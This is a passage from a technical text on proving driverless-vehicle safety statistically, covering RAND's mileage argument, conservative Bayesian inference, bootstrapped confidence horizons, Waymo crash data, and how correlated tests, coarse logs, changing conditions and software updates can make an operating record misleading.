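### RAND's 275 million miles

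Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, worked out how far a fleet must drive to show that it meets this standard. They used the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. A vehicle with exactly that pfm would drive n miles without a death with probability

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ,

which falls to 5% when n reaches 275 million. A fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, to be at least as safe as human drivers. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) puts this at more than 12 years of non-stop driving for 100 vehicles.

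At the time, every developer was far short of that distance. Automotive Fleet quoted Paddock as saying that the largest total was about 1.3 million miles, and that even 10 million would not support statistical conclusions about safety. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 90% chance of completing 10 million miles without a death.

It can take much longer to show that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. If their death rate were 20% below the human average, showing the improvement by RAND's method would take about 5 billion miles, and about 43 people would die in those miles. A fleet of 100 vehicles would need 227 years to drive that far.

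The calculation treats every mile as a separate trial with the same chance of a death. For this to hold, the vehicle must stay the same throughout the test, and the roads and weather must match those in the claim. Zhao and colleagues think the model is an acceptable approximation in many practical cases, although manufacturers keep updating their software. RAND's method also leaves out anything the engineers knew before testing began.

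Bishop (2016), writing in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* on a mailing list for safety engineers, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. Seat belts and airbags often prevent deaths in a crash, and driverless cars will still have them. He estimated from RAND's graph that about 1 million miles would be enough, which 100 cars could drive in a year. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

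### Giving credit for prior evidence

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) to RAND's problem, and extended the work in 2020. Their assessor starts with an engineering goal, the pfm that the developers aimed for, which plays the same role as the certified bound ε. In their examples, the goal is a hundredth of the human death rate, or one death in about 9.2 billion miles. The assessor then states a confidence, 1 − δ, that the vehicle met the goal before road testing began.

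The last belief is that hardware failures keep the pfm from falling below some limit, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in 10¹⁵ miles.

The table shows the miles needed for 95% confidence that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. Zhao and colleagues published the 69 million and 476 million figures. The other CBI figures follow from their theorem, and the 435 million figure comes from the standard calculation for one event.

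| Starting point | Total miles with no deaths | Total miles with one death |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's method, with no prior belief | 275 million | 435 million |
| CBI, 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal | 69 million | 1.56 billion |
| CBI, 50% confident | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| CBI, 10% confident | 476 million | 1.96 billion |

If no deaths occur, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal needs only a quarter of the road miles in RAND's figure. An assessor who starts out 95% confident needs none, because a vehicle that meets the goal is also safer than human drivers.

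"Confidence" means different things in the two methods. In RAND's method, 95% confidence means that a vehicle more dangerous than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test. In the Bayesian method, it means that the assessor assigns a 95% probability to the vehicle being safe enough. This is why an assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs more miles than RAND's method requires.

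The saving depends on a very strong prior belief. Before a vehicle has driven on public roads, an assessor who wants 90% confidence in the goal must already be 90% sure that it will cause no more than one death in 9.2 billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many earlier systems with similar proofs were found to be free of safety faults, and then allowing for weaknesses in that record. They are most hopeful about simple safety subsystems that can stop the car without machine learning, but say that finding support for such strong prior beliefs needs more research. Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, considers the necessary claims "not commonly believable as of now".

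Two expensive systems that engineers had verified before use still had serious faults, which is some reason for caution. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, point out that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start, and that the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

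Less demanding uses need far fewer miles. For farm or industrial vehicles in restricted areas, Zhao and colleagues consider a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles. Given 90% confidence that a vehicle meets that goal, supporting a claim of one failure in 1,000 miles takes about 830 failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 by RAND's method.

### The cost of one death

Suppose a company drives 69 million miles without a death and makes its claim, but then one of its cars kills someone. The company finds no fault in the design, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. According to the table, it must drive about 1.49 billion more miles without a death before it can make the same claim again.

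This requirement seems excessive. At the human death rate, we would expect about 17 deaths in 1.56 billion miles, so a fleet with only one has done very well. The requirement is so high because the stated beliefs allow the whole 90% probability to be placed at the lower limit of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. At that rate, the probability of even one death in 1.56 billion miles is only about 1 in 640,000. The other 10% can be placed just above the human rate, where the probability of a single death is about half that. The assessor is therefore comparing two explanations that both make the fleet's record extremely unlikely.

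A better-supported lower limit on the death rate would reduce the testing required. If accident statistics showed that tyre and engine failures alone cause at least one death per 100 billion miles, the total needed after one death would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 710 million.

The pessimism increases with the number of deaths. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a fleet with 43 deaths would need to drive 79 billion miles to support a claim that its death rate is at least 20% below the human average, about 12 times as many miles as with a uniform prior. They defend this as serving public safety, because CBI adds no hidden optimism. But 43 deaths in 79 billion miles is about one-sixteenth of the highest rate the claim allows. With that much data, an assessor would do better to revise the original beliefs than to have the fleet keep driving.

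### Assumptions that only seem cautious

Simplifying the calculation with assumptions that seem pessimistic can understate the miles required. For example, an assessor might assume that a vehicle that meets the engineering goal only just meets it. After a death, this is no longer the worst case, and the assumption would reduce the requirement from 1.56 billion miles to about 500 million.

Ignoring prior evidence can overstate confidence, though it too may seem cautious. An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence that the goal is met and stops at RAND's 275 million miles can claim only 68% confidence by the conservative method, not 95%.

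Using a worst-case prior from a different calculation is as misleading for cars as it is for the delivery robot. After 200 million miles without a death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence can be 98.7% confident that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers. But the prior that gives the highest expected death rate would put this confidence at 100%.

### From a verified network to prior confidence

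*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) describes how to obtain the prior belief from tests and proofs about a neural network that classifies inputs such as camera images. The network's failure probability is the chance that it misclassifies an input drawn from real use. Evidence from development gives some confidence in a bound on this probability, and a record of operation then increases that confidence through conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

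Zhao and colleagues divide the failure probability into three parts. The first comes from ambiguous inputs, which even people label differently, so no classifier can avoid every error. The second comes from the network's design, if no network of that design could match the best possible classifier. The third comes from training, if it does not find the best network the design allows. Developers try to reduce the second and third parts to zero, much as developers of simple software aim for perfection. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say how much a given development activity reduces either part.

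Verification can bound the failure probability more directly. Suppose a network reads a single number, such as the distance to an obstacle, and decides whether to brake. An engineer picks many distances for which the decision is correct, and a program proves that the decision stays the same for all distances within a small margin of each one. If these intervals cover 99.99% of the range, and every distance is equally likely in use, the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000.

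This bound assumes that the verification program is free of errors and that the correct decision is the same throughout each interval. If one interval runs from 9.9 to 10.1 metres and the car should brake only below 10 metres, the network is wrong for half the interval even though the proof is valid. The bound also simplifies by treating every distance as equally likely, whereas a real assessment would use the frequencies found in operation.

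The assessor therefore states a confidence that the bound is true, and CBI uses that confidence as an input. Zhao and colleagues include this confidence as a separate goal in the safety argument, but have no method for calculating it. They suggest estimating it from structured expert judgment and statistics on how often verification tools go wrong, and call a rigorous treatment an open challenge. They add that every decision based on a safety case faces the same difficulty.

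A closed-loop certificate would replace the proof about single inputs here. It would supply ε, but the assessor would still have to supply the doubt δ. The certificate covers the whole loop from sensing to movement and bounds the probability of failure per trip. This is more useful than an error rate per image, which is hard to translate into a crash rate. A car that processes ten images a second and misclassifies 1 in 10,000 makes about 3.6 mistakes an hour, and most of them may be harmless.

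Whether a bound of 1 failure in 1,000,000 trips is good enough depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose a trip is five miles long. If a failure is a crash serious enough for a police report, the certificate allows 0.2 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the United States have about 2.1, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). If every failure is a death, the certificate allows 20 deaths per 100 million miles, about 18 times the human rate.

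For crashes, a certificate could reduce the road testing needed to a modest amount. With 1% doubt about the certificate, 99.9% confidence that the car crashes no more often than human drivers takes about 1.2 million crash-free miles, compared with about 3.3 million from testing alone. However, the certificate's plant model would have to include other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, who are much harder to model than gusts of wind.

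### Bootstrapping confidence

A regulator may not need to know the lifetime death rate before letting a few vehicles onto the road. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini propose using a record without mishaps to support a claim only about the next stretch of operation. Each completed stretch then supports a claim about a longer one. They call this process bootstrapping, and it may already happen with airliners. They call the stretch that the evidence supports the confidence horizon.

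The calculation starts from the assessor's probability θ that the system has no dangerous design faults. Suppose the fleet has already completed some operation without a mishap, and the next stretch is k times as long. Let s be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the first part. The probability that the fleet survives the next stretch is then at least the lowest value, over all s between 0 and 1, of

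[θ + (1 − θ)sᵏ⁺¹] / [θ + (1 − θ)s].

A faulty system with s close to 0 would almost certainly have failed already, and one with s close to 1 is unlikely to fail soon, so the worst case lies in between. If θ is 90%, the chance of surviving a further distance five times as long as the record is at least 94%. Raising that chance to 95% over the same distance requires a θ of about 92%.

The length of the horizon depends heavily on θ. Bishop and colleagues give these values for 95% confidence:

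| Probability of no dangerous design faults (θ) | Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past operation | Horizon in calendar time if the fleet grows steadily, as a multiple of time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 72% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The horizons in the last column are shorter because a growing fleet accumulates operation faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total operation grows with the square of the time elapsed. The fleet reaches k + 1 times its present total when the elapsed time has grown by a factor of √(k + 1), so the horizon is √(k + 1) − 1 times the time elapsed so far. With a θ of 92%, one year of production without a mishap supports about another year and a half.

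A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. After five years of steady production, the horizon would be about 7.2 years, but it drops to 5.8 years if the company then opens a second, identical factory. A regulator therefore needs to know about expansion plans in advance, because the same record covers less time when more vehicles are on the road.

Strigini describes a fleet that starts with one vehicle for a year. With a θ of 92%, it could grow as follows:

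| Vehicle-years without a mishap so far | Vehicle-years in the next stage | Highest probability of a mishap in that stage | Average per vehicle-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 5 | 5% | 1% |
| 6 | 30 | 5% | 0.16% |
| 36 | 180 | 5% | 0.03% |

The risks in the third column cannot be added across the stages, because each is based on a different worst-case fault rate. Since there is a 92% chance that the vehicles have no dangerous design faults, the chance of completing all the stages without such a mishap is at least 92%.

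### Who carries the early risk

The table also shows an ethical problem with this approach. In the worst case, the first vehicle is about 300 times as likely to have a mishap in a year as a vehicle in the fourth stage. Its passengers and nearby pedestrians bear this risk so that later users can be safer, and although the passengers may have agreed to it, the pedestrians have not.

Strigini notes that the public may dislike the transfer of risk and the lack of control. He also cites a 2017 RAND estimate that introducing autonomous vehicles when they cause 10% fewer deaths than human drivers would save more lives over 30 years than waiting until they cause 90% fewer. This is a strong argument for starting early if the first vehicles are safer than human drivers. But nobody knows before the first stage whether they are, and the argument does not justify exposing bystanders to vehicles that may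 be worse.

Bootstrapping at least exposes fewer people while the doubt is greatest, and it lets a regulator size each stage to the risk. A company can also begin with safety drivers or on a closed site. But miles with a safety driver are evidence about the car and driver together, so some of the risk returns when the driver leaves.

Companies have their own reasons for caution. RAND warned that a public backlash after a crash could stop the whole industry. Strigini adds that a manufacturer still risks recalls and a grounded fleet if its prior confidence is badly wrong.

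### Using a certificate to enlarge a fleet

A belief in zero failures suits what Bishop and colleagues call Z-type vehicles, such as a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine. These perform limited tasks in a protected environment, and a simple safety monitor might well have no dangerous faults. If the horizon is five times the record, five years without a mishap cover the remaining 25 years of a small fleet's planned 30-year life. A-type vehicles are the opposite extreme. Consumers buy them in their millions and drive them on public roads, and few people would believe that their control systems have no faults at all.

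For complex systems, Bishop and colleagues suggest relying instead on something like quasi-perfection, a failure probability so low that the system is unlikely to fail in the period in question. The delivery robot's certificate gives grounds for believing that its failure probability is this low, and the table applies their reasoning to a growing robot fleet.

| Missions without a failure so far | Missions in the next stage | Lowest probability of no failure in that stage |
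|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 98.9% |
| 6,000 | 30,000 | 96.5% |
| 36,000 | 180,000 | 83% |
| 216,000 | 1,080,000 | 34% |

In the first stage, the certified bound and the 1% doubt contribute about equally to the risk. By the third stage, nearly all the risk comes from the bound, because a robot that fails once in 1,000,000 missions has a 16% chance of failing at least once in 180,000. A tighter certificate would let the fleet grow further before a failure becomes likely.

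Even a safe fleet on public roads will eventually have an accident. A single accident eliminates any belief that the system is perfect, and with it all confidence in future operation. Bishop and colleagues think this loss of confidence is reasonable early on. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. Later, their method gives no useful result for a fleet that has had one or two accidents. Once there have been enough accidents to estimate a stable rate, ordinary statistics can be used instead.

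### What the driverless record shows so far

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has reached that later phase for injuries. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so the fleet added nearly 4 million miles a week. At that pace, it would have passed RAND's 275 million in early July.

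The table compares Waymo's crashes with those expected from human drivers over the same distance. The counts are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The limits are the highest rates compatible with the record at 95% confidence, assuming a constant crash rate. For deaths, the human figure is RAND's national average.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Upper limit on Waymo's rate, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
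|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 0.76 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 0.36 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 0.029 | 0.21 |
| Death | At least 1 | About 3 | At least 0.017 | 0.011 |

For the first three outcomes, the upper limit is far below the human rate. The record supports the claim that these cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. It supports the same claim for serious injuries and deaths combined, although that figure is based on only three Waymo crashes.

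Waymo chose the methods for this comparison, so the human benchmark needs checking. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers do not report to police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out freeways.

Earlier comparisons also found fewer crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two journal papers by Kusano and colleagues. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The second covered 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Insurance claims provide a different kind of check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had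 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injury than human drivers. Compared only with recent cars that have driver-assistance features, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own figure.

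The overall IIHS figure involves more judgment. Companies must report even minor contacts, so the researchers had to decide which incidents an ordinary driver would have reported to the police, and they counted 22% of 736 reports. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's incidents, the reduction would have been about 37% instead of 68%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The fleet-wide average can be a poor guide to a particular city.

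### Why deaths are still out of reach

Waymo has now driven enough miles for RAND's original test, but that test requires a record with no deaths. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's safety figures, describes one death in the federal crash reports for June 2025 to May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove away.

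With one death, the requirement rises to 435 million miles. A higher human death rate would lower it, but not enough for Waymo to have met it already. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the American rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. Even at 1.4, a fleet with one death would need about 339 million miles. At its recent pace, Waymo could reach 435 million by spring 2027 if there were no further deaths.

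The motorcyclist's death is counted here, although the Waymo car did not cause it, because the human average also includes many deaths in which one of the drivers was blameless. A fair comparison that excluded it would have to exclude those too, which would lower the human rate and raise the number of miles needed. If the human rate halved, a record with no deaths would need to be twice as long, at 550 million miles.

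The national average is also a poor match for Waymo's driving because it includes freeways and country roads, while the benchmarks on Waymo's site cover city streets. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance. *Data* adds that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix problems around construction sites. Reaching 435 million miles on city streets would therefore not show that the cars are safer than human drivers on all American roads.

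Inferring a low death rate from the low injury rate, as Bishop's argument about seat belts and airbags suggests, assumes that driverless crashes are no more likely to be fatal than crashes involving human drivers. The evidence so far is encouraging, because serious crashes have fallen by a larger percentage than injury crashes as a whole. But a rare software fault could cause crashes at full speed without first causing many minor collisions that would reveal it, and three serious crashes are too few to rule that out.

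## When the operating record is itself misleading

A failure-free record supports a claim about P only when combined with a statistical model of how failures arise. The calculations so far have assumed that each mission is a separate trial with the same failure probability, that the log contains every relevant detail, that the mix of conditions stays the same, and that nobody changes the software. An assessor who doubts the plant model should doubt these assumptions too, because an error in any of them can make a long record seem like much stronger evidence than it is.

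### Missions that succeed or fail together

Failures often come in clusters. A storm can cause the delivery robot to fail on several missions in a row, and a program with a corrupted internal state may keep failing until someone restarts it. Clustering also produces long runs of successes, which makes a clean record more likely to occur by luck.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this with a model that has two unknowns, the failure probability P and the probability λ that one failure is followed by another. If λ equals P, the tests are independent. If λ is larger, they are positively correlated, and the probability that a success is followed by a failure is only

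(1 − λ)P / (1 − P).

Suppose λ is 0.9, so that failures come in bursts of ten on average. A protection system with P at 1 in 1,000 would then have a 63% chance of getting through 4,602 demands without a failure, compared with 1% if the demands were independent. A tester would need about 46,000 demands without a failure to get the same evidence as from 4,602 independent ones. If λ is 1, every test has the same result as the first, so a million tests give no more evidence than one. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* points out that a system with a failure probability just above 1 in 10,000 would then have an almost 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

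An assessor seldom knows λ but can state a probability that the tests are positively correlated. Salako and Zhao find the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim. If the record shows no failures, this prior places the correlated cases at λ = 1 and at a failure probability just above the claimed limit. The table applies their result to the robot for the claim that P is at most 1 in 100,000, with 1% doubt about the certificate.

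| Failure-free missions | Confidence if missions are certainly independent | With 0.01% probability of positive correlation | With 0.1% probability of positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 257,000 | 99.9% | 99.89% | 99.78% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.73% |
| 5,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 98.5% | 87% |
| 10,000,000 | Over 99.99% | 31% | 4.3% |

Confidence eventually falls because such a long record without failures would be very unlikely if the certificate were right. A robot that fails once in 1,000,000 independent missions has only a 1 in 22,000 chance of completing 10 million without a failure, while a robot whose missions are perfectly correlated is almost certain to do so if the first one succeeds.

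A small doubt about independence does little harm early in the operating record, or when the required confidence is low enough to allow for it. A claim with 99.9% confidence allows only 0.1% doubt in total. If the probability of positive correlation is 0.1%, confidence peaks at 99.83% after about 440,000 missions and never reaches 99.9%. In a more drastic example from Salako and Zhao, an assessor who assumes independence can claim with 99% confidence, after 100,000 failure-free tests, that P is at most 4.7 in 100,000. With a 0.35% probability of positive correlation, the limit rises to about 1 in 10.

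Negative correlation, in which failures tend to alternate with successes, makes almost no difference to the failure rate that can be claimed from a record with no failures, because a long run of successes is strong evidence against such correlation.

More missions of the same kind can't solve the problem, so the assessor needs evidence against the correlation. Engineers can restart the robot's software between missions, vary the routes and seasons, and check that the observers would notice a failure. A prior belief that the system may be perfect also helps. If the assessor gives a 70% prior probability to perfection and a 0.35% probability to positive correlation, confidence levels off at 99.5% instead of falling sharply.

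Oddly, a few failures can also help. A single failure among many successes rules out λ = 1. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after very many more successes. This works only if the assessor began with more confidence in the engineering goal than in positive correlation. Otherwise, the worst-case confidence after isolated failures is zero, however long the system then runs without another.

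### Failures that the log does not tell apart

A safety monitor in a driverless car can fail by missing a danger or by intervening when there is none. Some logs record that the monitor failed but not how. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates how this missing detail affects a claim about the total probability of failure per decision.

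In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that this total is at most 1.09 in 10 billion, and certain that each kind of failure has a probability of at least 1 in 10¹⁵. The monitor makes 900 billion decisions without a failure, which supports 95% confidence in a limit slightly above the target. It then fails once. The number of further clean decisions needed to restore the 95% depends on what the assessor knows about the failure:

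1. If the log gives no type, only the total failure probability matters. The worst case compares a monitor at the target with one just above the limit. Both are almost equally likely to fail once, so about 9 billion more clean decisions are enough.
2. If the log says "false alarm", the worst case changes. A monitor that meets the target might make almost all of its errors by missing dangers, with false alarms at the minimum of 1 in 10¹⁵. A monitor outside the limit could be about 110,000 times as likely to give a false alarm. Overcoming that evidence takes about 10 trillion clean decisions.
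3. If the assessor has a minimum for the total but not for each kind, a monitor that meets the target might never give a false alarm. One false alarm then eliminates the whole favourable part of the worst prior, and no number of successes restores it.

At ten decisions a second, the first requirement would take one car about 29 years and the second about 32,000 years.

The effect on the delivery robot is smaller but still matters. With one failure and a minimum total failure probability of 1 in 10 million, the robot needed about 465,000 missions to return to 99% confidence that P is at most 1 in 100,000. If that failure is logged as a missed alarm, and the minimum probability for each kind of failure is 1 in 20 million, the robot needs about 588,000 missions. If the assessor can justify a minimum of only 1 in a billion for missed alarms, with the rest of the total assigned to false alarms,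 it needs about a million.

A coarse log can support more confidence than the true detailed log, even when the assessor uses the worst possible prior. Conservative Bayesian inference finds the worst prior only for a given statistical model and body of evidence. For any one prior, the confidence from a coarse log is a weighted average of the confidences from all the detailed logs it could represent, and the true log may be one of those below the average.

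Under Salako and Muhammad's remedy, if the log shows two failures of unknown type, the assessor calculates the conservative confidence for two missed alarms, for two false alarms and for one of each, then uses the lowest. If there were no failures, a log that doesn't record failure types gives the same answer as one that does, so the correction is unnecessary.

Recording the type in the first place is better, but this can be difficult. When a monitor brakes and no collision follows, the car may have avoided one or stopped for no reason. To tell which, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, which requires the recorded sensor data and a simulation of other road users. The label then depends on another model, and Salako and Muhammad's calculations do not allow for incorrect labels.

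### Conditions that change

An icy winter can raise P above the certified bound even if the robot hasn't changed. Suppose the robot fails on 1 in 10 million dry missions and 1 in 10,000 icy ones. If 0.1% of missions are icy, P is about 2 in 10 million and the certified bound holds. In a winter when 5% are icy, P is about 5 in a million and the bound is false.

Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, estimates an accident rate for each driving condition and the share of miles a vehicle drives in each. The vehicle's overall accident rate is the average of these rates, weighted by their shares of miles. He could not find a public dataset with enough detail, so he illustrates the method with invented figures for five cars and five conditions. Each car drives 100 miles without an accident. The table gives average predictions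 calculated from his figures.

| | Share of the 100 miles in the worst condition | Predicted accidents per 1,000 miles, using the car's own data | Predicted accidents per 1,000 miles, using fleet data for the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 10% expected | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Car 1 | 7% | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Car 3 | 45% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The prediction for car 3 gets worse after 100 miles without an accident. Its clean record lowers the estimated accident rate in the worst condition from 6.6 to 5.8 per 1,000 miles. But the test also shows that the car spends much more time in that condition than expected, which raises the condition's estimated share of driving from 10% to 27.5%. In a model with one accident rate for all miles, the same record would only lower the predicted rate.

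Popov proposes that the cars pool their data on accident rates, while each uses its own mix of conditions. Pooling reduces the estimated rate in the worst condition to 4.7 accidents per 1,000 miles, because the fleet has driven 127 miles there and car 3 only 45. The maker could then warn the owners of cars used in dangerous conditions instead of recalling every car. A fleet average, about 2.5 accidents per 1,000 miles in this example, would hide the difference between cars 1 and 3.

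Separating the conditions also shows how little evidence the record holds about some of them. If 0.1% of the robot's missions are icy, a record of 257,000 missions contains only about 257 on ice. If none of those failed, the assessor can claim only that the robot fails on at most 1.2% of icy missions, with 95% confidence. In the winter when 5% of missions are icy, this limit would allow almost 6 failures per 10,000 missions, far above the certified bound.

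The method relies on miles being sorted correctly into conditions. Its basic form also assumes that beliefs about the accident rates in different conditions are independent, which is doubtful because one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. Popov shows that allowing for positive dependence makes high overall accident rates more likely, but he leaves open how to choose the strength of the dependence.

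### A record from an earlier version

Companies update their software often, and strictly speaking each update creates a new system with no operating record. If the robots complete 20,000 missions a month and receive new software every month, no version will reach the 257,000 clean missions needed for 99.9% confidence that P is at most 1 in 100,000.

Engineers have long used the records of older mechanical equipment to assess its replacements. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to software with conservative Bayesian inference. The argument needs a belief that the new version's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. The same reasoning applies when an unchanged system moves to a new environment that the assessor believes is no harder.

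If the assessor is certain that each version is no worse than the last, missions under all versions count equally, and the fleet reaches 257,000 missions after 13 months. Such certainty is hard to justify for a neural network, because retraining can change every weight, and a network that makes fewer mistakes overall may make new ones in situations the old one handled well.

Suppose instead that the assessor has 1% doubt about whether the new version is no worse than the old one. The old version has completed 257,000 clean missions, which leaves 0.1% doubt about the claim for that version. Adding the two doubts suggests 98.9% confidence in the new version. The worst case is slightly lower, at 98.6%, because the long clean record can increase the doubt about the change. The record makes it more likely that the old version was extremely good, and an extremely good version is easier to make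 worse.

The new version then needs about 295,000 clean missions of its own to reach 99.9% confidence. With no record from the old version, it would need about 335,000, so the 257,000 earlier missions save only 40,000. Reducing the 1% doubt about the change would help more. Engineers could do this by running the new network on recorded inputs from old missions and examining every decision that differs. This does not fully reproduce driving, because a different decision would change what happens later in the mission.

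*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) applies this kind of argument to driverless cars. Salako and Muhammad also describe a later study that adds prior confidence that the software has no faults. In that study, the earlier record improves the claim when there is little data from after the change.

With a certificate, an engineer can also prove the bound again for the new network. If both proofs use the same plant model, the old missions remain useful evidence about friction, motors and gusts. But the new network may operate the machine differently. If it takes ramps faster, for example, the old missions provide little evidence about friction at those speeds.

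### A condition missing from both the model and the record

The most serious problem for a certificate is a dangerous condition that the plant model omits and the test missions never encounter. The proof covers every state in the model but not this condition, and the missions succeed because nothing in them triggers the failure.

The robot that always fails on wet leaves on a steep ramp meets that condition once in 100,000 missions in normal use. In this example, the assessor's 1% doubt consists of 0.8 percentage points for ordinary modelling errors, which would raise P to 1 in 1,000, and 0.2 points for a condition missing from the model, like this one. The table shows the total doubt that remains after a clean record, depending on where the tests took place.

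| Failure-free missions | Doubt if the tests meet the condition as often as normal use does | Doubt if the test area has no steep ramps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.20% |
| 100,000 | 0.08% | 0.20% |
| 1,000,000 | Below 0.0001% | 0.20% |

The first 10,000 missions remove almost all the doubt about ordinary errors, wherever the missions take place, but they hardly change the doubt about the missing condition. Hundreds of thousands of missions will eventually expose that problem, but only if the test area has steep ramps.

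Salako and Zhao note that the same thing can happen when a test-generation procedure never produces the inputs on which the software fails. They conclude that an assessor needs other evidence to rule out such explanations before relying on the successes.

The 0.2% also limits how far clean missions can lower the bound on the probability that the next mission fails. Earlier, 1,000 clean missions reduced the robot's bound to 4.7 in a million, assuming the tests were representative. If 0.2 percentage points of the doubt concern a condition that the tests cannot reveal, and nothing limits how often that condition arises in use, the bound stays at about 2 in 1,000 however many clean missions the robot completes. This is very pessimistic if the condition is leaves that the robot meets once in 100,000 missions. It is more plausible if the company tests in June and then deploys its whole fleet in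 the first snow.

Before the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, the risk assessment included tsunamis but gave extreme ones such a low probability that a very high seawall seemed unnecessary, according to Popov. The regulator discovered an error in the seawall calculations shortly before the earthquake and tsunami, but the operator was slow to act. Years of operation without an extreme tsunami could not have revealed the mistake.

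*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that industry standards focus on reducing risk from specifically identified hazards, whereas a vehicle without a driver operates in an open world. Once someone has thought of wet leaves, engineers can add them to the plant model and test the robot on a leaf-covered ramp without waiting for 100,000 ordinary missions, but they can't do this for a hazard nobody has thought of. Reviewers who did not build the model and accident reports from other fleets may uncover some of these hazards.

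Separate protection can limit the harm from the remaining 0.2%. If the emergency brake still prevents 999 out of 1,000 failures in the unknown condition, that 0.2% adds only 2 in a million to the bound.

The company can also restrict where the robot operates. For example, a rule that keeps it off ramps steeper than those in the test record protects it from wet leaves on steep ramps, even if nobody anticipated the leaves. The rule works only if the robot reliably recognises such ramps, and it does not protect against a new hazard on a familiar street.
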